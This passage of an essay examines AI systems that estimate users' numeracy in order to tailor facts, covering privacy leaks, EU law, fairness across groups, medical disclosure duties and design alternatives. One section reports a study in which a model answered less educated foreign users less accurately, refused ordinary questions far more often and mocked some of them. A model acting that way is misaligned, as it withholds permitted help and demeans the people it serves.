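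Participants recognized the right attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. On a second measure, which also gave credit for ruling out the other attributes, they averaged 0.58. Random answers would score 0.40 and answering "likely" every time would score 0.50, so participants did only a little better than someone could without reading the comments. Those who used chatbots more often did no better.

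Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28 percent of their rewrites hid the attribute, compared with 50 percent of ChatGPT's. In one comment, the writer said people respected them more for "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still inferred the occupation. ChatGPT successfully hid it by removing any mention of driving.

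Rewording was the most common strategy and the least successful. Replacing a detail with something vaguer worked more often. (The researchers compared strategies in a sample with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the comparison can't show how often each strategy would work in general.)

Numeracy would probably be harder to hide than an occupation. A person can avoid mentioning their job or city, but to hide poor numeracy they would have to write about numbers as a numerate person does, or avoid asking about numbers they don't understand. If they didn't ask, they wouldn't get the explanation they need.

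### How could the profile cause harm?

The most obvious danger is that the profile reaches someone else. A thief could steal it, or a company could reuse it for a purpose the user never intended. For example, a health app might estimate a user's numeracy to explain test results and later give the estimate to an insurer. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways systems built on language models can leak users' information. It also warns that criminals can use such models to infer personal traits from public posts and write scams for each victim. With a ready-made profile, they could skip the inference.

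Someone with the profile could also exploit the user without lying. In the earlier clinic example, a perfect profile produced about 11 extra treatments per 100 users, because the clinic could share the true result of a marker test only with people whom the result might persuade to accept treatment. Even if the profile identified each type correctly only 60 percent of the time, the clinic would gain about 2 extra treatments per 100 users. A system serving the users might rightly ignore such a weak profile, but a seller with a million customers could make a lot of money from it. Checking the seller's statements for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because every statement would be true.

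The system's answers can also reveal the profile. Suppose a system simplifies 90 percent of its answers to users it has rated low in numeracy, and 30 percent of its answers to everyone else. A simplified answer then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that a user's colleague knows this policy and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the user is rated low. After seeing one simplified answer, the colleague should raise that estimate to 43 percent, and after seeing three simplified answers to unrelated questions, to 87 percent.

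The colleague has learned only the system's rating of the user. If the system rates people correctly only 60 percent of the time, that rating is poor evidence of the user's ability, but the colleague may not know that. Du and colleagues discuss side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns private information from indirect signals. If simplified answers were usually shorter, an observer could use their length as such a signal without reading them.

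### What does EU data protection law require?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, covers this kind of profile. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyze or predict things such as their health, reliability or behavior. Estimating someone's numeracy from their messages to predict how they will respond to a fact fits this definition.

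Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends partly on how closely it relates to the old one, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. A company that estimated users' numeracy to explain test results in a health app would have trouble justifying the use of those estimates to set insurance prices. The rule protects people less if the company states several purposes from the start, although it needs a legal basis for each.

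Users can ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them, including any estimate linked to their name. They can also have inaccurate data corrected, but this right is harder to apply to a prediction. If a profile records a 70 percent chance of low numeracy, a highly numerate user can't easily show that the number is wrong, because it leaves a 30 percent chance that their numeracy isn't low.

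Under the GDPR, a company must stop profiling someone for direct marketing if they object. It can continue some other kinds of profiling despite an objection if it has compelling reasons. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Automatically rejecting a job application could qualify, but choosing which fact to display usually wouldn't.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health and political opinions, among other kinds, but not to data about numeracy. A profile that recorded a learning disorder or a user's politics would need to meet the stricter rules, even if the system held that information only to predict how the user would read a table.

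Some of these rules may change. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position would reduce companies' duty to inform people in low-risk situations and clarify when pseudonymous data counts as personal. The same data could be personal for the company that holds it but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. This could matter for user profiles because a seller may be able to exploit the profile of "user 48213" without learning the user's name.

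Another proposed article would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI, so they generally wouldn't need consent, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. People would keep the right to object. The Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems called the plan a "digital expropriation". The proposal isn't law yet, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will start only after the European Parliament agrees on its position.

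### Is low numeracy a protected vulnerability?

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts a person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the company didn't intend the distortion.

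*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* limits the ban to people whose vulnerability results from belonging to one of the listed groups, so low numeracy alone does not qualify someone for protection. The ban could protect someone whose difficulty with numbers comes from a disability or from cognitive decline in old age. One example in the guidelines is an AI system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them expensive medical treatments or unnecessary insurance.

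People in poverty could also qualify, since the guidelines mention their lower digital literacy. But a healthy 40-year-old with a good income who never learned to work with percentages would not. The clinic could profit equally from all of them, because it only needs to know that they misread test results, not why.

The healthy 40-year-old may have some protection under a separate ban on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban protects everyone, but it applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and the significant-harm condition is also met. The guidelines suggest that this ban could cover exploiting loneliness, which the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not. Choosing true facts because a buyer will misread them is arguably manipulative, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.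 The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 without changing either ban. The amendment adds bans on certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Council of the EU, 2026). It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but not all of its provisions applied from that day.

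There has been little time to see how the bans work in practice. They have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had little experience with it.

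The amendments also delay rules that could matter if employers or insurers used such profiles. The AI Act classifies many AI systems for screening job applicants or pricing life and health insurance as high-risk. The extra duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027.

### Don't doctors and teachers do the same?

Defenders of profiling can reply that good doctors and teachers also judge how well people understand numbers. A doctor who sees that a patient is confused may switch from percentages to "about one in ten", and few patients would call that an invasion of privacy. The European Union's *Recital 29* (2024) also explains that the AI Act's bans do not cover lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards.

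This is a good defense of forming an estimate, but a weaker one of storing it. Doctors and teachers keep records, but mostly of things like diagnoses and grades, which the patient or student can usually see. A stored score can last for years unless someone updates it, whereas a doctor's impression that someone struggles with percentages may fade before the next visit or change as soon as the patient asks a sharp question.

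A mistake in a profile is harder to escape when many services share it. A patient whom one doctor underestimates can see another, who forms a fresh impression. If a person's health, banking and shopping apps all used the same profile, the same mistake would affect all three.

Doctors and companies differ even more in how they can reuse what they know about people. A company can copy millions of profiles in minutes. A doctor who sold impressions of patients could describe only the ones they remembered, and would break a duty of confidentiality. Doctors can still have conflicts of interest, and one who earns a fee for each treatment may be tempted to use what they know about a patient.

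The comparison with doctors is strongest for a system that estimates a user's numeracy during a conversation, uses the estimate only in that conversation and then deletes it. Similarly, one participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted the chatbot to use an inference in a temporary chat and not keep it afterwards.

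## Is it fair to tell different people different facts?

A user's profile can change what the system tells them, even if the system deletes the profile after one conversation. Two people with the same test result could get different information, and neither would know. Whether that is fair depends on what the system should keep equal between users.

### What should be equal?

One standard of fairness is to tell everyone the same facts. Another is equal understanding, where each user's final belief correctly reflects the facts they saw. A system could also aim for equally good decisions, however much each user knows.

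These standards can conflict, as the earlier example of the positive test shows. Suppose the Bayesian user, who rightly declines treatment after the test, is numerate, and the user who neglects the base rate and wrongly accepts it is less numerate. The app tells the numerate user fact B, the marker result. It could tell the other user any of three things:

| What the less numerate user sees | Same facts? | Equal understanding? | Expected payoff (0.005 for the numerate user) |
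|---|---|---|---|
| Fact B, the marker result | Yes | No | −0.175 |
| Fact A, the test explained in counts | No | Yes | 0 |
| A plain verdict on whether treatment is worthwhile | No | No | 0.005 |

A less numerate user who is shown the marker result still accepts treatment. If shown the counts instead, this user reads the test correctly and declines, but never hears about the marker. The verdict takes both tests into account, so a less numerate user who follows it chooses as well as the numerate user does. But the less numerate user couldn't explain the choice, or adjust it if they feared the treatment more than the app assumed.

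The app could meet all three standards by telling both users fact A. Both would then read the test correctly and decline treatment. But it is hard to call that fairer, because the numerate user would do slightly worse than with fact B and the less numerate user would gain nothing from the change.

Fact selection by value of information doesn't aim at any of these standards, and some users may gain far more from it than others.

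### Who would get the simpler version?

The best evidence on who has low numeracy comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The latest round, in 2023, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 25 percent scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. People at Level 1 can use common percentages when the problem is explicit and takes one or two steps, but the Down's syndrome problem in percentages took five steps.

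The table combines the OECD's figures with those in the UK government's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 PIAAC National Report for England*. All the figures are OECD averages except the two shares by age, which are for England.

| Group | Average numeracy score | Share at Level 1 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish upper secondary school | 229 | 46% |
| Finished upper secondary school | 259 | 25% |
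| Has a degree or similar qualification | 290 | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 273 | 14% (England) |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 247 | 29% (England) |
| Men | 267 | 24% |
| Women | 258 | 26% |

A system that gave simpler facts to everyone at Level 1 or below would therefore give them to people who left school early more than four times as often as to graduates. It would do so even if it measured numeracy perfectly and never recorded anyone's education. In England, it would also give them to people aged 55 to 65 about twice as often as to people aged 25 to 34. (A single survey can't show whether numeracy declines with age or older people learned less mathematics at school.)

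The difference between groups depends on the cutoff the system uses. At Level 1, men and women differ by only two percentage points. But if the system reserved its most detailed facts for people at Level 4 or above, about 18 percent of men and 10 percent of women would get them. The designers might choose that cutoff for reasons unrelated to sex and still give those facts to many more men than women.

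People also have limited control over how numerate they become. Adults with at least one parent who has a degree score 49 points higher on average than adults whose parents didn't finish upper secondary school. The OECD's *How learning evolves across the life course* finds that family background and schooling shape early gaps in skills, which often widen after compulsory education ends. A system that gave less numerate users fewer facts could add to a disadvantage that began in childhood, but clearer facts could reduce it.

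### Who pays for the mistakes?

A system that hasn't tested its users might guess their numeracy from their education. According to the OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?*, when one of two adults has low literacy or numeracy and the other doesn't, education alone identifies the one with low skills about 70 percent of the time. Adding traits such as occupation and parents' education raises this to 78 percent.

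Suppose 100 people who left school early and 100 graduates have all tested positive for the illness. The app rates every early leaver as less numerate and every graduate as numerate. Based on the shares in the table, its rating is correct for 46 of the early leavers and 90 of the graduates, or 68 percent of the whole group.

The app wrongly rates 54 people as less numerate, all of whom left school early. If they read the test correctly, fact A tells them nothing new, and they miss the marker result. About 7 of the 54 have the marker, and those people decline a treatment that would have been worth accepting. The explanation they see is clear and accurate, so they have no reason to suspect that the app left anything out.

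The app also makes 10 mistakes about graduates. If these people neglect the base rate, they accept treatment after seeing fact B and lose an average of 0.175 each, a larger total loss than from the other 54 mistakes. A fair assessment has to count both kinds of mistake, because overall accuracy doesn't show who suffers from each. Testing people's numeracy would also be fairer than guessing it from their schooling, though a test would still misclassify some of them.

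A language model that guesses about someone from their writing may be confidently wrong too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models including GPT-5.6 Sol, reports mistakes about writers' ages and poorly calibrated confidence in those guesses.

### When a model gives some people worse answers

So far the app has chosen simpler facts deliberately, but a language model can also give some people worse answers without anyone intending it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B the same multiple-choice questions, each time adding a short description of the person asking. One described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. Another described a man from a small Russian village who had little schooling and wrote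 in broken English.

The models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from a benchmark called SciQ. The researchers also asked the questions with no description, for comparison. In one experiment, they matched the hobbies and writing style in pairs of descriptions so that the people differed only in education. These are the shares of science questions that the models answered correctly:

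| Person described | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 78 to 66 percent for this person. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this experiment, though it fell by two or three points on the science questions with another set of less educated people. Llama did worse on the science questions with every description, including that of the more educated American, so low education can't fully explain its errors.

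Across the experiments, Claude also refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no description of the user and 3.0 percent from less educated Americans. The other two models refused fewer than 2 percent of questions from each group. When someone described as less educated asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this wasn't related to fishing, cars or village life and suggested another subject. It gave other users the correct answer. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of those Claude gave to less educated users.

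The descriptions were cruder than most real profiles. A language model wrote many of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions may exaggerate stereotypes and therefore the results. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, but a chatbot with a memory of its user might add a similar description to every question without the user seeing it.

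The models in this study are more than two years old, and newer studies have varied the language of the question instead of describing the user. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models writing requests worded in more and less fluent English. The models echoed weaknesses in vocabulary and organization, though not spelling mistakes, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a separate language model judged answers to questions in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew to be worse than answers to questions in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese.

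Results were better on questions with fixed answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave models 433 engineering questions in two languages and found no significant difference in accuracy between the languages for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study could have missed gaps smaller than about five points, but a 26-point gap like Claude's in 2024 would have been obvious. A model that is equally accurate in both languages might still treat two people differently when it has descriptions of them, and only a test that varies the description can show whether it does.

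Unintended errors differ morally from deliberate tailoring, because nobody chose them and they help no one. But a user who gets a short, simple answer can't tell whether the designers chose it as the most useful one or the model did worse because of the user's profile.

Designers who tell a model that a user has low numeracy may only want it to use counts instead of percentages, but this information could also make the model less accurate or more reluctant to answer. They could check by asking the same questions with and without this information and comparing which facts appear and how many are correct.

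### Is one text for everyone any fairer?

People who favor tailoring can argue that equal concern for users requires more than giving them all the same text. When West and Brase gave people the same natural frequencies and the same diagram, the more numerate group succeeded about six times as often as the less numerate group. A uniform text can therefore serve numerate people best, even if its writers didn't intend that.

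Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that most people with lower numeracy succeeded once the problem was simple enough. The text may therefore be too hard, and everyone could have an easier one. This is a good reason to improve the common text first. There is still a case for tailoring, because more numerate people still did better and some facts can't be made that simple.

### What does a doctor owe a particular patient?

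British law already requires doctors to consider what matters to the individual patient. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had insulin-dependent diabetes, so there was a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. She told her doctor she was anxious about the delivery, but the doctor didn't mention this risk. The doctor's policy was not to, because most such patients would then ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and a lack of oxygen caused severe injury.

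The court ruled for Mrs Montgomery. A doctor must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second part of this test comes from an Australian case about an operation that could blind a patient in her only working eye, a risk that mattered more to her than to most people.

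The ruling also supports adapting explanations. A doctor does not meet the duty by overwhelming a patient with technical information the patient can't reasonably be expected to grasp, or by merely getting a signature on a consent form. Deciding how best to explain a risk takes skill, and the court leaves that decision to the doctor.

But the ruling doesn't allow a system to replace one important fact with another. Under the court's test, what the doctor knows about a particular patient adds to the list of risks that any reasonable patient should hear about. A fact selector with room for only one sentence instead leaves out a fact when it replaces the marker result with counts. The test is also based on what matters to patients, not how well they calculate, so low numeracy doesn't justify leaving out a serious risk.

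A lack of time is also a weak excuse. The UK Supreme Court considered the objection that doctors can't discuss every risk in a normal appointment, and answered that the law must require even hurried doctors to pause for the discussion. An app's designers have even less excuse, because they decide how much room it has for information.

Doctors may withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but the court said they must not use this exception to prevent a choice they consider unwise. They also needn't discuss risks with patients who make clear they don't want to hear about them. An app could similarly let users ask for fewer facts, which is different from predicting that they would do better with fewer.

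The ruling covers doctors and, with some adjustment, other health professionals. It doesn't require doctors to measure anyone's numeracy. It places no duty on a shopping assistant, and it leaves open whether a health app must meet the same standard.

### Does tailoring respect the user's judgment?

A system that selects facts by their value will sometimes hide a true fact because it expects the user to misread it, such as the favorable trade forecast for the shopkeeper who overreacts. Critics can call this paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. Mrs Montgomery's doctor also predicted what patients would choose if they knew a fact, and withheld it to prevent that choice.

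An older view in British law was more sympathetic to withholding information from patients. In the 1985 case *Sidaway*, Lord Templeman said that too much information could get in the way of restoring a patient's health. In *Montgomery*, Lord Kerr and Lord Reed replied that the law should treat patients as far as possible as adults who can understand uncertainty and accept responsibility for their choices. They called it untenable to assume by default that patients can't understand medical matters. It would be just as hard to defend assuming this about everyone who scores low on a numeracy test.

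Defenders of fact selection can answer that the two cases differ. Lady Hale, another of the judges, wrote that the doctor's view seemed to rest partly on a moral preference for vaginal birth, not on medical judgment alone, and that a patient was entitled to weigh the options by her own values. The shopkeeper wants to make money and will lose it by overreacting to the forecast, so hiding the forecast would serve the shopkeeper's own goal.

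It is fair to distinguish users who misunderstand the facts from users who have different values, but a system may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose a user accepts treatment after a positive test, although the chance of illness is only 7.5 percent. The user may have neglected the base rate, or may dread the illness so much that a 7.5 percent chance justifies treatment. The choice is the same in both cases, so a system that assumes a mistake could hide facts from someone who understood everything and has different values.

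The judges' remedy was for the doctor to explain why one option seems better, after making sure the patient knows the considerations on both sides. An app could likewise show the shopkeeper the forecast and add that it is only weak evidence. This respects the user's judgment more than saying nothing, but it takes more space, and some people will still overreact. When a fact would probably lead to serious harm and no explanation works, the system has to choose between protecting people and being open with them.

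### Can people compare notes or object?

Tailoring can also leave people without shared facts. Suppose two parents each ask the app about a treatment for their child, and it tells one about a side effect and the other about the success rate. They may argue for some time before realizing they have read different things, and neither can easily catch an error in what the other read. This is a nuisance for a couple, but the same problem could affect voters discussing a new law.

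Lord Kerr and Lord Reed pointed out that people can now learn about treatments from the internet, support groups, leaflets and drug labels, so few depend entirely on one doctor. An app's users could also look elsewhere, which partly answers the objection. But people look for a missing fact only if they suspect something is missing, and a leaflet helps the parents settle their argument because both of them get the same text. Making a shared text clearer, as Gustafsson and colleagues did by adding percentages to the political table, can help people while still giving everyone the same facts.

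The hardest objection to answer is that people can't contest a choice they don't know about. Letting users see and correct their profiles would help someone the system had wrongly rated as less numerate. But a user who sees "numeracy: low" still doesn't know that the app left out the marker result. To object to that, the user needs to know which facts the app left out, or at least be able to open them.

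## Can a system choose well without profiling its users?

An app that doesn't rate its users' numeracy has no rating to leak, sell or get wrong, but it still has to decide which facts to show first. It could show everyone the same facts, make those facts easier to use, let users open more facts, let them set the level of detail, or ask them what they have understood. Each method fails different users, and designers can combine them.

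### One selection for everyone

A designer who wants a uniform policy first has to decide what makes one fact better than another when users differ. The average rule chooses the fact with the highest average value across all users:

choose f to maximize Σ p(t) × V(f, t)

As before, p(t) is the share of users of type t and V(f, t) is what fact f is worth to them. The worst-case rule looks at losses instead. A user's loss from a fact is how much less they gain from it than from the fact that suits them best. The rule finds the largest loss each fact causes to any type of user, then chooses the fact for which that number is smallest:

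choose f to minimize the largest value, over types t, of (value of the best fact for t − V(f, t))

The two rules can disagree. Suppose a savings app has room for one fact about a fund, either its past growth or its yearly fee. Most users treat past growth as weak evidence and benefit a little from it, but a fifth of them overreact and invest money they will soon need. With invented payoffs:

| Fact | Steady users (80%) | Users who overreact (20%) | Average value | Largest loss |
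|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth | 5 | −10 | 2 | 11 |
| Yearly fee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A system that follows the average rule chooses past growth. One that follows the worst-case rule chooses the fee, because past growth leaves users who overreact 11 worse off than the fee would, while the fee leaves steady users only 4 worse off.

Neither rule is always fairer. The average rule allows serious harm to one user in five. But if only one user in a hundred overreacted, past growth would be worth 4.85 on average, and the worst-case rule would still select the fee, losing almost 4 per user to protect 1 percent of them. In the earlier example of the positive test, where a fifth of users neglect the base rate, both rules lead to explaining the test in counts.

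A uniform policy can keep most of the benefit of tailoring or only a little. In the positive test example, it keeps about 90 percent of what a perfect profile would achieve. In the savings app, a perfect profile would yield 4.2 per user, so the average rule keeps just under half of the benefit and the worst-case rule about a quarter.

The worst-case rule requires a list of the types of user and how each fact affects them, but not how common each type is. The average rule also requires each type's share of users, which a designer can estimate from an anonymous experiment. A designer may not need to identify types at all. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from records of past decisions how people respond to different presentations of AI advice, with no explicit model of how they update,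 and then picks a presentation for each case. In three tests, one with simulated responses, it did at least as well as the alternatives. The records have to cover the options well, so the method is little help with a fact the system has never shown anyone.

### Clear formats and coarse messages

Designers can also improve how they present the facts. Natural frequencies help many people, but most people in West and Brase's experiments still got the answer wrong with them. Another approach is to use a coarse message, which replaces an exact number with a category such as "above 50 percent".

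Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 149 American loan specialists. Each specialist decided whether to approve 50 real loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. An AI model had estimated the chance that each applicant would repay on time. The specialists saw ten applications in each of five conditions:

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
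|---|---|
| The application alone | 67.8% |
| The application and the AI's exact score | 69.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| The application and whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Specialists decided better when they knew only whether the score was above 50 than when they knew the score itself. The advantage was 4 percentage points, or about 3 after Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for which applications people happened to see. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that 50 would be the best cutoff, because correct approvals and correct denials paid the same. The other two cutoffs did no better than the exact score, so a coarse message helps only if the designer puts the cutoff in the right place.

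Less information can help because the specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. The AI had already used everything in the application, so a perfect reasoner would have followed its score and been right 82 percent of the time. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 35 percent chance of repaying, and the AI's score is 55. If the specialist starts from even odds and treats the two as separate evidence, the odds are 0.54 × 1.22 = 0.66, or 40 percent, and the specialist wrongly denies the loan. Now suppose the specialist hears only that the score is above 50, and that such scores average 75. This is stronger evidence than a score of 55, so the odds become 0.54 × 3 = 1.6, or 62 percent, and the specialist approves the loan.

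A coarse message works when the user should mostly follow the system, which isn't always the case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 2,000 American adults judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants were right 68.9 percent of the time without an AI assessment, 72.3 percent with the AI's exact probability and 72.5 percent with a version that had only three levels, so the coarse message did about as well as the exact one. Participants could search the web while the AI could not, so they often had information it lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a two-level message, much like the one that worked for loans, would be best if the only goal were to make people follow the AI.

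Estimates of what tailoring would add also differ between the two experiments. Agarwal and colleagues split people into halves by how well they had understood the instructions, and separately by accuracy, effort and overconfidence, then worked out the best policy for each half. Using separate policies raised predicted accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The common policy was already close to maximizing average accuracy, and small adjustments near a maximum make little difference, so people have to differ a lot before separate policies are worthwhile.

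Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted a larger gain from personal cutoffs. They chose each specialist's cutoff using that person's past decisions, which gave 45 percent of specialists a cutoff other than 50 and raised predicted accuracy by another 2.5 points. If that prediction is right, the common message provides about three fifths of the total improvement over the exact score, and the rest requires the kind of profile these methods are meant to avoid.

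In a separate task with balls and urns, some specialists changed their estimates too much after each draw, and others showed strong base-rate neglect. Both groups did worse than their colleagues on loans without the AI, but gained more from its help. Men gained 4.8 points when the message "above 50" replaced the exact score, while women gained only 1.4, although men and women did equally well without the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong suspect that men were more willing to rely on it.

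A coarse message also doesn't work for anyone whose threshold differs from the designer's. A patient who dreads an operation might want it only if the chance of illness is above 80 percent, and can't tell from "above 50" whether it is.

### Layered answers

The app can avoid losing that detail by putting the main point first and every other fact one tap away. This design needs no data about the user, and it answers the objection that people can't contest an omission they don't know about. Its benefit depends on how many people open the other facts.

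The closest evidence comes from the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, in which 1,501 people saw a link to a Google search beside each statement. They clicked it in 36 percent of cases, although they earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They reported using some outside source in 64 percent of cases, so many looked things up in their own way. An app's second layer would be quicker to read than a page of search results, but nobody pays an app's users for accuracy, so they could open it more or less than 36 percent of the time.

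Letting users open a second fact would compare well with a weak profile even if only 36 percent of them opened it. In the earlier case, two equally common types of user each need a different fact. If 36 percent of the users who need the fact the app didn't show open it, the app gains 36 percent of what a perfect profile would add. A profile that is right 60 percent of the time gains only 20 percent of that. This assumes that people are as likely to open a fact they need as one they don't, and that reading both harms nobody.

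People may be least likely to look further when they most need to. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds, and they clicked the link less often. That is sensible if the AI is right, but a user who misreads a confident first line has no reason to open the second, so layering will fail many of the people who jump to conclusions. Designers could use the first line to tell users what the second contains. For example, "A second blood test changes this result" gives users a specific reason to tap, unlike "More information."

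### Letting users choose the detail

A setting for simple or detailed explanations stores information about the user, but only what the user chose to disclose. It works well if people know what helps them, but the evidence on that is discouraging. Participants in West and Brase's study, for example, rated the screening test about equally useful whether or not it was described in natural frequencies, though far more of them understood it when it was.

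Dreyfuss and Hoong offer a more direct test, because their specialists had tried every format before choosing one. They could have no AI, a yes/no message with a cutoff of their own, or the exact score:

| Format in which they did best | Chose no AI | Chose the yes/no message | Chose the exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application alone | 57% | 22% | 22% |
| A yes/no message | 19% | 31% | 50% |
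| The exact score | 13% | 34% | 53% |

Specialists who did best without the AI mostly declined it. The others were poor at choosing between the two kinds of AI help, a yes/no message and an exact score. Among those who accepted AI help, 38 percent of people who had done best with the message chose it, and 61 percent of people who had done best with the score chose that. The average of the two is about 50 percent, which is what choosing at random would give.

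Chance makes this failure look bigger than it is. Each person made only ten decisions per condition, and at that number the score of someone who is right 70 percent of the time will typically vary by about 14 percentage points. Many people therefore probably scored highest with a format that was not the best one for them. The cutoffs people asked for are better evidence, because they can be compared with the results of the whole group. Many specialists wanted a cutoff above 50, though the cutoff of 70 had produced the fewest correct decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this may come from a professional habit of looking for clearly good applicants. Habit may also explain why 40 percent of those who chose no AI had never used AI, about twice the share in the other groups.

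This evidence suggests that a setting users choose themselves would keep little of the benefit of tailoring how facts are presented. It fails people who overestimate their own ability, since they have no reason to ask for the simpler version. A setting is more useful for things people do know about themselves, such as how much time they have or whether they want to hear about rare side effects.

### Asking what the user now believes

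A system that can ask someone how they understood a fact doesn't have to guess. Doctors and nurses call this teach-back. The patient explains what they just heard in their own words, the nurse corrects any misunderstanding, and the patient tries again until the explanation is right. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of the method and judged that it had worked in 19.

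Some of the results for teach-back are large. Among 209 emergency patients, those whose nurses used teach-back recalled 82.1 percent of their discharge instructions, compared with 70.0 percent for the others. In a randomized trial with 408 emergency patients of low health literacy, the teach-back group better understood their instructions for medicines, self-care and follow-up. In a study of 42 people with asthma or a similar lung disease, 86 percent used their inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and everyone did after a second. *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* (2026) reports that 55 percent of 105 heart-surgery patients fully mastered what nurses taught them with teach-back, compared with 40 percent of 105 who had routine care.

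The evidence is weaker than 19 successes in 20 studies suggests. Only nine of the studies were randomized trials, and Talevski and colleagues rated just four of the 20 as strong. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (2026) cites a newer meta-analysis of adult patients and their carers that found no consistent effect on knowledge. People became more confident and followed advice better, but even those findings had low certainty.

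Results also differ on how long the benefit lasts. In a study of 171 people with diabetes, the teach-back group remembered more than the others immediately afterward, but not two weeks later. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (2026) describes a nurse-led program whose heart-failure patients still knew more after 90 days. When a system chooses facts for a user, the immediate effect matters most, because the user often decides within minutes.

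#### How an app could do it

After a positive test, the health app could ask, "Out of 100 people with this result, how many do you think have the illness?" A Bayesian user would say 7 or 8, and the app could move on to the marker result. A user with a = 0.4 would say 56. The app would then explain the test in counts and ask again, and if the second answer was no better, it could try a picture or give a plain verdict. It would delete the answers afterward.

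This measures updating directly. A numeracy or reflection score is only a poor predictor of whether someone will make a mistake. The user's answer shows whether they have made one about this fact, in which direction and how large it is. The app doesn't need to estimate a or b, because the decision depends only on the user's resulting belief. If users answer honestly and the explanations work, the app could do nearly as well as it would with a perfect profile.

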